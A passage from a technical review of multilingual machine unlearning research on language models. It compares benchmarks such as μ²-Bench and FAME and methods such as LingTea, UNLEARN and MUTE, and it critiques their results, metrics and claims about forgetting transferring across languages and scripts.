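Both held-out languages in that study are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. Hwang and colleagues, largely the same group, later published a broader benchmark, μ²-Bench. They invented 250 people with 20 attributes each, such as a favourite season or biggest fear, and wrote the same 5,000 questions in 12 languages. They trained the models on facts about 200 of these people and used the other 50 as unfamiliar examples for a membership inference attack.

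The benchmark has two settings, which differ in the script of the training languages.

| Setting | Training languages | Held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Latin-script training | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Urdu |
| Non-Latin training | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | English, Latvian, Korean, Urdu |

Each group of four contains two high-resource and two low-resource languages. As before, the researchers taught and unlearned the facts in all the training languages together, for two, six or ten people. They tested four methods on Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and LingTea, the multilingual method Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024.

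GPT-5.4-mini produced the translations, using a dictionary of definitions to prevent mistakes such as confusing the month of March with marching. People checked the translations by translating them back into English, but no native speakers read them. Names again stayed in Latin letters, which removes one barrier between scripts that may have mattered in the TOFU experiments but also makes the test less like real questions in Korean or Urdu.

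Before unlearning, the facts had spread to the held-out languages more fully in Gemma than in Qwen. Gemma answered about 79% of the forget-set questions correctly in those languages in both settings. Qwen answered about 42% correctly after learning in Latin-script languages and 26% after learning in the others. The next table gives the share of forget-set questions each model still answered correctly after unlearning, averaged over the three forget-set sizes. Each cell gives the figure for the training languages first and the held-out languages second.

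| Model and script of training languages | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | LingTea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Latin | 100% / 79% | 97% / 75% | 97% / 74% | 94% / 74% | 93% / 72% |
| Gemma, non-Latin | 100% / 79% | 96% / 77% | 90% / 69% | 92% / 75% | 91% / 68% |
| Qwen, Latin | 100% / 42% | 92% / 37% | 75% / 31% | 84% / 34% | 45% / 20% |
| Qwen, non-Latin | 100% / 26% | 34% / 14% | 28% / 12% | 35% / 14% | 23% / 8% |

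Gemma barely forgot anything in either group of languages. Qwen forgot much more, especially after learning in non-Latin scripts. Random guessing from the benchmark's lists of possible answers would be right about 10% of the time, so Qwen's 8% accuracy with LingTea suggests that almost no usable knowledge of the forget set remained in the held-out languages.

### How far ahead LingTea was

Hwang and colleagues compared the methods on seven measures: the probability of the correct answers, the share of correct written answers, four versions of the separability score and the membership inference attack. With two models, two settings and three forget-set sizes, this makes 84 comparisons for each group of languages. LingTea came first in 58 comparisons in the training languages and 72 in the held-out languages. Its average margin over the strongest competitor was 15.0 points in the training languages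 and 27.9 in the held-out languages.

These averages are hard to interpret because they combine measures with different scales. The easiest measure to understand is the share of written answers that were correct. With LingTea, this share was on average 8.9 points lower than with the best competing method in the training languages, and 4.4 points lower in the held-out ones. The largest gap in the held-out languages was 17.5 points, when Qwen was made to forget six people after learning in Latin-script languages. In one Gemma run, LingTea did worse than all three other methods.

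Some of its largest margins come from KSS-PR calculated from probabilities. The researchers express each separability score $K$ relative to that of a reference model that learned only the retained facts:

$$\frac{K - K_{\text{reference}}}{K_{\text{reference}}}$$

A value of 0 means the unlearned model separates the two groups as well as the reference does. In the Qwen run with the 17.5-point gap, LingTea scored 16% below the reference on KSS-PR in the held-out languages, while the other methods scored about 97% below. But when the researchers calculated KSS-PR from written answers, every method in every run scored 92% to 99% below the reference in the held-out languages.

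This test is demanding because the reference model was trained on the retained facts in the held-out languages as well as the training languages. The unlearned models were never trained on any facts in the held-out languages, so even perfect unlearning could leave them well short of the reference. A fairer reference would be a model trained on the retained facts in the training languages only.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it. However, LingTea may have done better partly because it was trained with larger updates. The researchers adjusted each method's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, until the retained answers in the training languages kept 90% of their probability. LingTea's learning rate was up to nearly four times that of gradient difference, possibly because LingTea protects retained facts with a frozen teacher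 copy of the model. The same protection might also help in a single-language model. Running LingTea with the same teacher but without its language-dependent weighting would show how much the multilingual design contributes.

LingTea also unlearned too much in some runs. In five of the six LingTea runs, the membership inference attack indicated that the forget set in the held-out languages was less familiar to Qwen than to the reference model. The models' average scores on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, mostly stayed close to their starting levels, but the CLLPU experiments showed that a general test can miss the loss of related facts.

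### Forgetting by script and resource level

Hwang and colleagues found no general pattern by script or resource level in the held-out languages. The table below shows how often each group had more forgetting, measured as the percentage drop from its score before unlearning. Each model has 24 results, one for each combination of four methods, two settings and three forget-set sizes.

| Comparison in held-out languages | Gemma, by probability | Qwen, by probability | Gemma, by written answers | Qwen, by written answers |
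|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages forgot more | 7 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Latin-script languages forgot more | 11 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The clearest pattern is in Qwen, where the probability of the correct answers always fell more in Latin-script languages, whatever script the training languages used. But the pattern disappears in Qwen's written answers, which usually showed more forgetting in non-Latin-script languages.

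Gemma's probabilities somewhat support the idea that forgetting spreads more easily within a script. Forgetting was greater in the Latin-script languages in 9 of 12 results when the training languages used the Latin script, and in 2 of 12 when they did not. Gemma's written answers don't show this pattern, perhaps because they changed so little.

Resource level had no consistent effect either. After Gemma had learned in non-Latin scripts, its probabilities for the forget-set answers always fell more in low-resource Latvian and Urdu than in high-resource English and Korean. In English and Korean, the average probability rose slightly in 6 of the 12 results. In the same setting, Qwen's written answers always showed more forgetting in English and Korean. Among the training languages, Qwen's probabilities fell more in the high-resource ones in 19 of 24 results, while Gemma's results were evenly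 split.

Some of these percentages are based on very few answers. When Qwen had learned two people's facts in non-Latin scripts, it answered only 7 of the 80 forget-set questions correctly in Latvian and Urdu before unlearning, so the 57% fall after NPO means four fewer correct answers. Each script group also has only two held-out languages, so one unusual language can determine the result. The benchmark therefore doesn't rule out the effect of script that Xiang and colleagues found, particularly since it keeps names in Latin letters.

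### When a model answers in the wrong language

All these results depend on recognising a correct answer, which is harder when unlearning changes the language a model replies in, an effect researchers call language confusion. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced an extreme case in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*. They invented 40 people, taught several models seven facts about each person in five languages, and then unlearned some of them in English only. Judging by the scores, the forget set probably had only 14 questions per language, covering two people.

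One model, Qwen2-7B, began to answer almost everything in Chinese. The table shows its results after unlearning with gradient difference, scored first by exact match and then by ChatGPT, which judged whether an answer contained the same information in any language.

| Asked in | Forget set, exact match | Forget set, judged by meaning | Retain set, exact match | Retain set, judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
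| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 1% | 94% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% |

The model scored zero on exact match in every language except Chinese, even on the retain set, which covers the people it was supposed to remember. Judged by meaning, its answers were correct for between 36% and 64% of the forget set and at least 90% of the retain set. Without the retain-set scores, a researcher might have concluded from the zeros that forgetting had transferred perfectly across languages.

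To measure how often this happens, Hwang and colleagues cut each answer into short overlapping fragments and had a program identify the language of each one. Their N-Mix score is the percentage of fragments in a language other than that of the question, averaged over four fragment lengths:

$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6}\frac{\text{fragments of length } n \text{ in another language}}{\text{all fragments of length } n}$$

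Qwen2 scored 100 for questions in English, German and Russian, 96 in Korean and 0 in Chinese. Llama 2, trained mainly on English, averaged 0.27. Llama 3.1 scored 99 in English, where it tended to reply in Spanish, but 9 in German and close to 0 in the other languages tested.

The researchers suggest that unlearning lowers the probability of particular English words, and that a multilingual model can meet this objective by using words with the same meaning in another language. A mainly English model cannot do this. As evidence, they report that Qwen2 switched to Chinese and Llama 3.1 to Spanish, in each case the language whose internal representations were most similar to those of English. The differences in similarity were small, though. In Llama 3.1, the similarity was 0.94 for Spanish and 0.93 for German.

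Two other findings support the explanation better. Confusion almost disappeared when Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English, so it had no learned Chinese answers to give instead. It also nearly disappeared when the researchers unlearned the facts in all five languages.

But replacing English words can't explain why Qwen2 also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, since the unlearning had not penalised any German or Russian text. It even answered English questions about the retained people in Chinese, although gradient difference had rewarded it for answering them in English. The training seems to have changed the model's general choice of language, perhaps because it penalised English answers too strongly.

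After unlearning in several languages, a model may still mix languages within a reply. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues found replies that switched language for only a word or phrase, such as "lobos" for "wolves". One such word would barely raise the N-Mix score, so the score can miss this kind of mixing. A mixed reply does not always show that the model remembers the fact. When asked about a mother who was a teacher, the model once replied in English but used the word "jardineira", which means gardener.

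Probabilities have the same weakness as word matching. If a model shifts probability from "wolves" to "lobos", the expected English answer becomes less likely even though the fact is still in the model. This could have exaggerated the forgetting in earlier experiments that used probabilities, including those on TOFU in ten languages. A judge that compares meanings avoids this error if it accepts answers in any language, as the μ²-Bench judge did.

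### Tests that cannot follow a fact between languages

Some multilingual benchmarks cannot show whether a fact is gone from every language, because they use different facts in each one. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 invented actors and film directors, with 20 facts about each. It describes 200 of these people in English and a different 200 in each of French, German, Italian and Spanish, so each fact appears in only one language. The benchmark can test whether unlearning works in Italian for facts written in Italian, but not whether those facts survive in German.

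The scores are also hard to compare with those from μ²-Bench. Savelli and colleagues used SacreBLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the expected answer. A Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters scored 29 on the forget set without having learned it, because a wrong answer such as "Monica Hughes was born on 1984-07-26" shares most of its words with the right one. A correct answer in another language could score below 29, which would make a fact the model still knows appear more thoroughly forgotten than one it never learned.

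Unlike the other benchmarks, FAME includes requests to remove single facts. Someone might want a model to forget their phone number but keep their list of films, so Savelli and colleagues tested the removal of single facts as well as whole people. In the one-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered the forget-set score from about 80 to 38 for whole people, but only to 65 for single facts. Training the model to say it didn't know lowered the score to almost 0 for whole people, but again only to 65 for single facts. To forget a whole person, a model can learn to refuse every question containing their name, but to forget one fact, it has to treat two questions about the same person differently. The gap between the two tasks was much smaller in a three-billion-parameter model.

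If researchers translated FAME's facts into all five languages, they could test such requests across languages. For example, they could check whether a model that no longer gives an actor's phone number in German also stops giving it in Italian, and whether it can still name the actor's films in both.

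## Removing the parts of a model that languages share

Researchers can try to remove the representation of a fact that several languages share, instead of unlearning the fact in one language and checking how far the effect spreads. If this works, they don't need to translate the forget set into every language. Two groups tried this in early 2026, one by subtracting directions from a model's weights and the other by confining unlearning to a single layer. Both report forgetting in languages they had not used for unlearning. Their results are promising, but the tests were weaker than the conclusions suggest.

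### A fact as a shared part and a language part

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), researchers modelled a fact's internal state as a part for the answer plus a part for the language:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

To test this, they blended the model's states for the same question in two languages. The model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the answer and the language are at least partly separable. Xiang and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the late layers, so it doesn't seem to target the shared part.

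Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested more directly whether languages share facts. They trained small models on English and one other language, then looked for facts that a model knew in both. For each fact, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to recalling it in one language, switched them off, and measured how much less probable the correct answer became in the other. They compared this drop with the one caused by switching off the other language's own neurons:

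$$\frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $d$ is the drop in the answer's log-probability, and $b$ is the drop after switching off neurons for an unrelated fact. A ratio of 1 would mean that recall in one language depends as much on the other language's neurons as on its own. Switching off the other language's neurons did hurt recall, but less than switching off the language's own. Removing only what languages share might therefore leave some knowledge behind.

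### How UNLEARN works

Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, described a method for removing a task, such as solving maths word problems, by subtracting it from the weights. It has three steps:

1. **Find the task's directions.** The researchers take a network with the same structure as the model, replace its weights with random ones, and train it on the task one layer at a time. They force each layer's weight matrix $T$ to be the product of two narrow matrices, so it can use only a few directions (16 in their main tests).
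2. **Separate them from other tasks.** They break $T$ down into its main directions $v_k$, and do the same for a similar task that the model should keep, which gives directions $u_j$. From each $v_k$ they subtract whatever lies along the $u_j$:

$$v_k' = v_k - \sum_j \frac{v_k\cdot u_j}{u_j\cdot u_j}\,u_j$$

3. **Remove the rest.** They rebuild a matrix $T'$ from the new directions and subtract it from the model's own weights $W$, leaving $W - T'$.

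For example, if the unwanted task points along $(3, 4)$ and the task to keep points along $(1, 0)$, step 2 leaves $(0, 4)$, and the part they share, $(3, 0)$, stays in the model.

Lizzo and Heck tested the method on Llama 2 70B. Without step 2, removing the ability to solve word problems cut the word-problem score from 0.48 to 0.02, but also cut the score on simple arithmetic from 0.99 to 0.63. With step 2, the word-problem score fell to 0.09 and the arithmetic score only to 0.96. When they tried to remove arithmetic while protecting word problems, the arithmetic score fell only to 0.83. They suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie almost entirely within those for word problems, which leaves little to subtract.

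The same problem should arise with languages. The English and Spanish versions of a fact presumably overlap heavily, so protecting the Spanish version would leave most of the English one in place. To remove a fact from every language, researchers have to target the overlap. The 2024 tests removed whole skills rather than individual facts, which Lizzo and Heck left to later work.

The case for UNLEARN rests on its results, because it isn't obvious why step 1 should work. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same task with quite different weights, so directions found in one may have no meaning in the other.

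### Seven versions of the invented authors

In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck applied the method to TOFU in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. They used English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. The models had to forget 10% of the invented authors, or 20 people covered by 400 questions. Lizzo and Heck do not say in which languages the models had learned the facts.

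They tested three generations of models from Mistral, three generations of Llama, and Aya 23. No method passed the test for forgetting in Spanish on the two oldest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2. The table shows UNLEARN's results for Llama 3, which they did not test in Chinese. Each cell gives forget quality, which is the p-value from TOFU's comparison of truth ratios. They counted any value above 0.1 as a pass.

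| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish | Asked in Italian | Asked in Hindi | Asked in romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

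By this test, forgetting transferred between all three European languages in both directions, but never between any of them and Hindi in its own script. More forgetting transferred in both directions when Hindi was written in Latin letters. Aya 23 showed the same difference between scripts after unlearning in English, with 0.040 for Hindi in its own script and 0.149 for Hindi in Latin letters, and 0.046 for Chinese in characters and 0.153 for Chinese in Latin letters.

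Unlearning in romanised Hindi worked as well on native-script questions (0.153) as unlearning in the native script did (0.154), but unlearning in the native script just missed the pass mark on romanised questions. Skow and colleagues found hardly any transfer between the scripts in either direction, but they used different unlearning methods and measured the probability of the answer.

Lizzo and Heck describe the collateral damage as minimal, which fits English better than Hindi. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 kept 97% of its model utility in English, 86% in Spanish and 69% in Hindi. After unlearning in Spanish, it kept only 47% in Hindi but still failed the test of forgetting in that language.

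### What a pass means

Lizzo and Heck describe forget quality as a comparison between the unlearned model and the original one, but then a high value would mean that unlearning had changed nothing. Maini and colleagues, who defined the measure, compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model. Lizzo and Heck's description is probably a slip, because the models scored close to zero before unlearning, and comparing the original model with itself would have given 1.

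The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, one draws a curve showing what share of the questions has a truth ratio below any given value. The test statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With 400 questions for each model, the p-value is roughly

$$p \approx 2e^{-400D^2}$$

The next table uses this formula to turn the Llama 3 scores for unlearning in English back into gaps.

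| Asked in | Forget quality | Gap before unlearning | Gap after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 29 points | 7 points |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 27 points | 8 points |
| Italian | 0.249 | 31 points | 7 points |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 31 points | 10 points |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.174 | 26 points | 8 points |

Unlearning in English closed most of the gap in both Spanish and Hindi, and only about two percentage points separate the pass in Spanish from the failure in Hindi. Larger failures are more meaningful, such as the gap of about 19 points that remained in Italian after unlearning in Hindi.

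Even where the test detected no difference, a gap of 7 or 8 points may be real, and a larger forget set might reveal it. The results also depend on the threshold, and at the 0.05 that Maini and colleagues used, unlearning in romanised Hindi would have passed in all five versions. The test also doesn't show the direction of a difference, so a model can fail because it remembers too much or because unlearning has damaged it. For example, Llama 3 scored far below 0.001 after gradient ascent, when its utility was zero.

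### Comparison with other methods

UNLEARN was the only method in the study whose effect passed the test in a second language. The table shows results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. FLAT adjusts the training loss using only the forget set.

| Method | Utility in English | Forget quality in English | Utility in Spanish | Forget quality in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | below 0.001 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
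| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 | 0.51 | 0.197 |

Most of the rival methods had ruined the model in Spanish, so their scores are weak evidence of whether forgetting transfers. None of the rival methods passed in English either, although FLAT would have at the 0.05 level. In the ten-language experiment by Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, gradient difference left answers about the retained authors largely intact in other languages. Their forget set was a tenth the size of Lizzo and Heck's, but the contrast still raises the question of whether Lizzo and Heck's settings suited the rival methods.

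NPO may also have been at a disadvantage because Lizzo and Heck appear to have left out the retain-set term that Zhang and colleagues added to make it work on the same 10% task in English. On smaller forget sets, NPO forgot better than UNLEARN in English. When the forget set contained 1% of the authors, NPO scored 0.79 on forgetting and UNLEARN scored 0.30, though NPO's utility fell to 0.46, compared with 0.61 for UNLEARN.

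Lizzo and Heck developed UNLEARN and list their US patent application on modifying language models for specific tasks. They have an interest in the outcome, so a comparison by another group would carry more weight.

Some of the figures also need checking. Mixtral's forget quality for unlearning and asking in English is 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another. Its successor, Magistral, scored exactly 0.010 higher than Mixtral in all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian. Nine separate experiments are very unlikely to produce the same difference, so at least one set of figures probably contains an error.

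This makes it harder to judge the claim that newer models forget better across languages. Llama 4 kept more of its utility than Llama 3 in nearly every case. But of the 20 combinations with different source and query versions, Llama 3 passed nine and Llama 4 passed nine or ten. Llama 4's count is uncertain because the study gives both 0.285 and 0.085 for native-script Hindi after unlearning in romanised Hindi. The score for romanised Hindi after unlearning in English fell from 0.174 in Llama 3, a pass, to 0.095 in Llama 4, a failure.

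### Unlearning in several languages at once

Lizzo and Heck also unlearned in all of a model's languages except one, then asked questions in the remaining language. In Llama 4, the score for Spanish was 0.423 after this joint unlearning, compared with 0.218 after unlearning in Italian alone, the best single source. The score for English rose from 0.254 to 0.310.

They report an improvement for every language left out, but their tables contain exceptions. In Aya 23, Spanish scored 0.165 after joint unlearning and 0.248 after unlearning in English alone. In Magistral, the corresponding scores for Italian were 0.210 and 0.211.

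Native-script Hindi reached 0.123 in Llama 4, but the unlearning text included the same questions in romanised Hindi, so this result tests transfer between scripts more than between languages. The same applies to Chinese. Leaving both versions of a language out of the unlearning text would show whether joint unlearning also affects languages it was not trained on.

If joint unlearning works, the next problem is which languages to include. Skow and colleagues developed a method called COVER for choosing a small number of them. It uses harmless text, so nobody has to translate the forget set before choosing. For each pair of languages, they measured how much more similar the model's internal state for a sentence was to that of its translation than to that of the closest unrelated sentence. With $M_{s\to t}$ for this margin between a source language $s$ and another language $t$, the simpler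 version of COVER picks the set $S$ of source languages that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

Here $T$ contains the languages that get no unlearning text. Only the closest source matters for each of these languages, so adding a second source near the first gains little. A more elaborate version also learns from the results of earlier unlearning runs.

Compared with uniform selection of source languages, COVER reduced the knowledge that remained in the other languages by 8% to 27% on average. Skow and colleagues also found that combining the languages that worked best individually did not reliably give a good set, possibly because strong sources tend to remove knowledge from the same languages and leave it in the same others. COVER also improved transfer on real text, in a test with 100 news documents that people had translated into eight languages.

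### Removing the shared part and the remainder

In their most interesting experiment, Lizzo and Heck targeted the representation that the languages share. They used UNLEARN to find the directions for the forget set in each language, and a plot of these directions for Aya 23 showed considerable overlap. They then used the separation step to divide the directions into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each language, at right angles to the common part, and removed these parts one at a time.

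When the common part was removed, the model passed in every language and its utility stayed high. Removing one language's remainder caused strong forgetting in that language, little or no forgetting in the others, and a modest loss of utility. These results appear in a graph, without numbers in the text.

If the results hold, a model needs both the part that languages share and the part specific to Hindi to recall a fact in Hindi, so removing either would prevent recall. This would explain why unlearning sometimes spreads to other languages and sometimes doesn't. It would also let developers choose between removing a fact in every language and removing it in only one. None of the six methods in the CLLPU benchmark could confine forgetting to one language.

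Lizzo and Heck call this causal evidence for a shared representation. It is stronger evidence than a measurement of similarity, because they changed the model and observed the effect. But they do not report removing random directions of the same number and size, which would show how much forgetting any comparable change to the weights causes. They also do not compare the sizes of the common part and the remainders, and removing a large common part could affect every language simply because it is a larger change.

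The evidence also comes from invented facts, which the models learned from close translations of the same questions. Facts that a model learned from unrelated texts in different languages might overlap less across languages. Running the same two removals on CLLPU would test the method on real events and show whether the model retains closely related facts.

### Changing a single layer

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) looked for the shared part in a layer of the network instead of in directions within the weights. Their method, MUTE, freezes every layer except one and applies an existing unlearning method to that layer. MUTE relies on the view, described in *Paths Not Taken*, that a model moves from language-specific processing to a shared stage and back.

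They used two measures to find the shared stage. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts by comparing the model's states for every pair of questions within one language, which gives a table of similarities $K$. It then compares this with the corresponding table $L$ for another language:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC measures how strongly two such tables agree. CKA is high when questions that are similar to each other in English are also similar in Hindi.

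The other measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), takes sentences with different meanings and checks whether those in the same language are closer together than those in different languages:

$$\mathrm{LRDS} = \text{mean similarity}_{\text{same language}} - \text{mean similarity}_{\text{different languages}}$$

An LRDS near zero means that the layer does not group sentences by language. Li and colleagues selected layers with above-average CKA and an LRDS no more than $\alpha$ times its minimum. They recommend choosing $\alpha$ by looking at the curves, and used 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B (selecting layers 8–23), 4.4 for BLOOM (layers 5–22) and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B (layers 19–24).

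Li and colleagues used 203 high school chemistry questions as the forget set, to stand in for dangerous knowledge, and a retain set covering history and law. They first trained the models on both sets in every language they tested, then made them unlearn the chemistry set in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Their main method was RMU, which pushes the model's internal states for the forget set towards a random vector while keeping its states for the retain set close to what they were.

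The table averages accuracy over all the languages tested for each model, including those left out of the unlearning.

| Model and layer changed | Inside the selected region | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | | 75% | 59% |
| Llama, layer 2 | no | 1% | 22% |
| Llama, layer 9 (chosen) | yes | 1% | 55% |
| Llama, layer 16 | yes | 0% | 57% |
| Llama, layer 30 | no | 74% | 59% |
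| Qwen, before unlearning | | 43% | 15% |
| Qwen, layer 2 | no | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen, layer 12 | no | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen, layer 19 (chosen) | yes | 16% | 13% |
| Qwen, layer 23 | yes | 34% | 14% |
| BLOOM, before unlearning | | 14% | 8% |
| BLOOM, layer 2 | no | 0% | 6% |
| BLOOM, layer 5 (chosen) | yes | 0% | 6% |
| BLOOM, layer 29 | no | 13% | 8% |

In Llama, changing layer 9 removed chemistry knowledge in German, French, Hindi and Italian as thoroughly as in the three source languages. Changing layer 2 also did this, but it cut the history and law score in German from 58% to 1%. Unlearning worked almost as well when German, French and Italian were the source languages instead, with average scores of about 1% for chemistry and 54% for history and law.

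The rule for choosing the layer did not work as well in Qwen. Layer 12 lies outside the selected region, yet changing it removed far more chemistry knowledge than changing layer 19 and only slightly more knowledge of history and law. Layer 23 belongs to the shared region by Li and colleagues' own thresholds, although they present it as an example of a layer that is too deep. BLOOM had learned too little for its results to provide much evidence about preserving knowledge.

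The best layer also depended on the unlearning method. Applying SimNPO to layer 3 of Llama left chemistry at 1% and history and law at 60%, slightly above the 59% for history and law at the chosen layer, 9. Changing an early layer therefore does not always cause multilingual damage. A third method, SLUG, makes a single large update. Applied to its chosen layer, 20, it still left chemistry at 35% and cut history and law to 31%. With all three methods, changing layer 30 of Llama removed little or nothing.

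When von Rad and colleagues gave each language a fairer share of a model's vocabulary, the model's representations became much more similar across languages in the early and middle layers, but training on a second language helped the first no more than before. This is another reason to be cautious about choosing layers by similarity, since similar representations may not indicate where a change will carry over.

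Li and colleagues compared MUTE with gradient ascent applied to all layers. In the same three source languages, one learning rate left chemistry at 1% but history and law at 20%, and a lower rate left chemistry at 56% and history and law at 62%. A rate between them might have done better. More importantly, the two approaches differed in method as well as in the layers they changed. Applying RMU or SimNPO to every layer would isolate the benefit of choosing one layer.

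To check whether the knowledge was gone, they decoded the states of the middle layers directly into words. In English, the correct chemistry answer fell from 29% to 1.5% after the change to layer 9. They conclude that the model had lost the knowledge and was not just failing to express it. But the figure was 23% before they taught the model the chemistry questions, and a model that had only lost what it learned should return to about that level. RMU trains the model to produce nearly random states for these questions, so unreadable states show that the training worked, but not necessarily that the facts are gone from the weights.

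The test also cannot show whether the model lost knowledge of physics or biology, because the retain set covers history and law, which are far from chemistry.

### Whether passing a test makes information inaccessible

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck argue that researchers should stop treating success on one benchmark as evidence of privacy. They distinguish between behavioural forgetting, where a model appears to have forgotten information on a particular test, and inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information through a specified set of methods. These methods, which they call access paths, include rewording the question, translating it, writing it in another script and retraining the model to bring the fact back.

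Their argument needs only one counterexample. If a model passes a test in English but fails when someone asks the same thing in Hindi, the English result did not establish that the information was inaccessible. They accept that no set of tests can prove inaccessibility, but propose three levels of increasing difficulty: the original questions, the same questions in other forms, and deliberate attacks. In response to the objection that broader testing takes many resources, they say a less demanding test is fine as long as developers claim only that the model passed it.

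Lizzo and Heck say that the October paper's language results come from the January study, and the full table for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 is the same in both, so these results are not new evidence. The October paper adds a check of the translations. Bilingual reviewers examined 400 examples per version and accepted between 93% (Chinese in Latin letters) and 99% (Italian). The paper also describes forget quality correctly.

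Lizzo and Heck drew different conclusions from the same figures in their two papers. In January, they concluded that UNLEARN achieves reliable forgetting across languages. In October, they used its failures in Hindi to show how fragile forgetting is. The figures fit the second conclusion better, because Llama 3 failed in 11 of the 20 combinations with different source and query versions.

Even so, a failed test does not prove that someone could extract the information. Llama 3 also lost 31% of its utility in Hindi after unlearning in English, and general damage alone can make a model differ from the retain-only one. Lizzo and Heck report no Hindi answers that reveal a forgotten fact. Skow and colleagues support the argument more directly, since their models often gave forgotten facts in full after unlearning in English.
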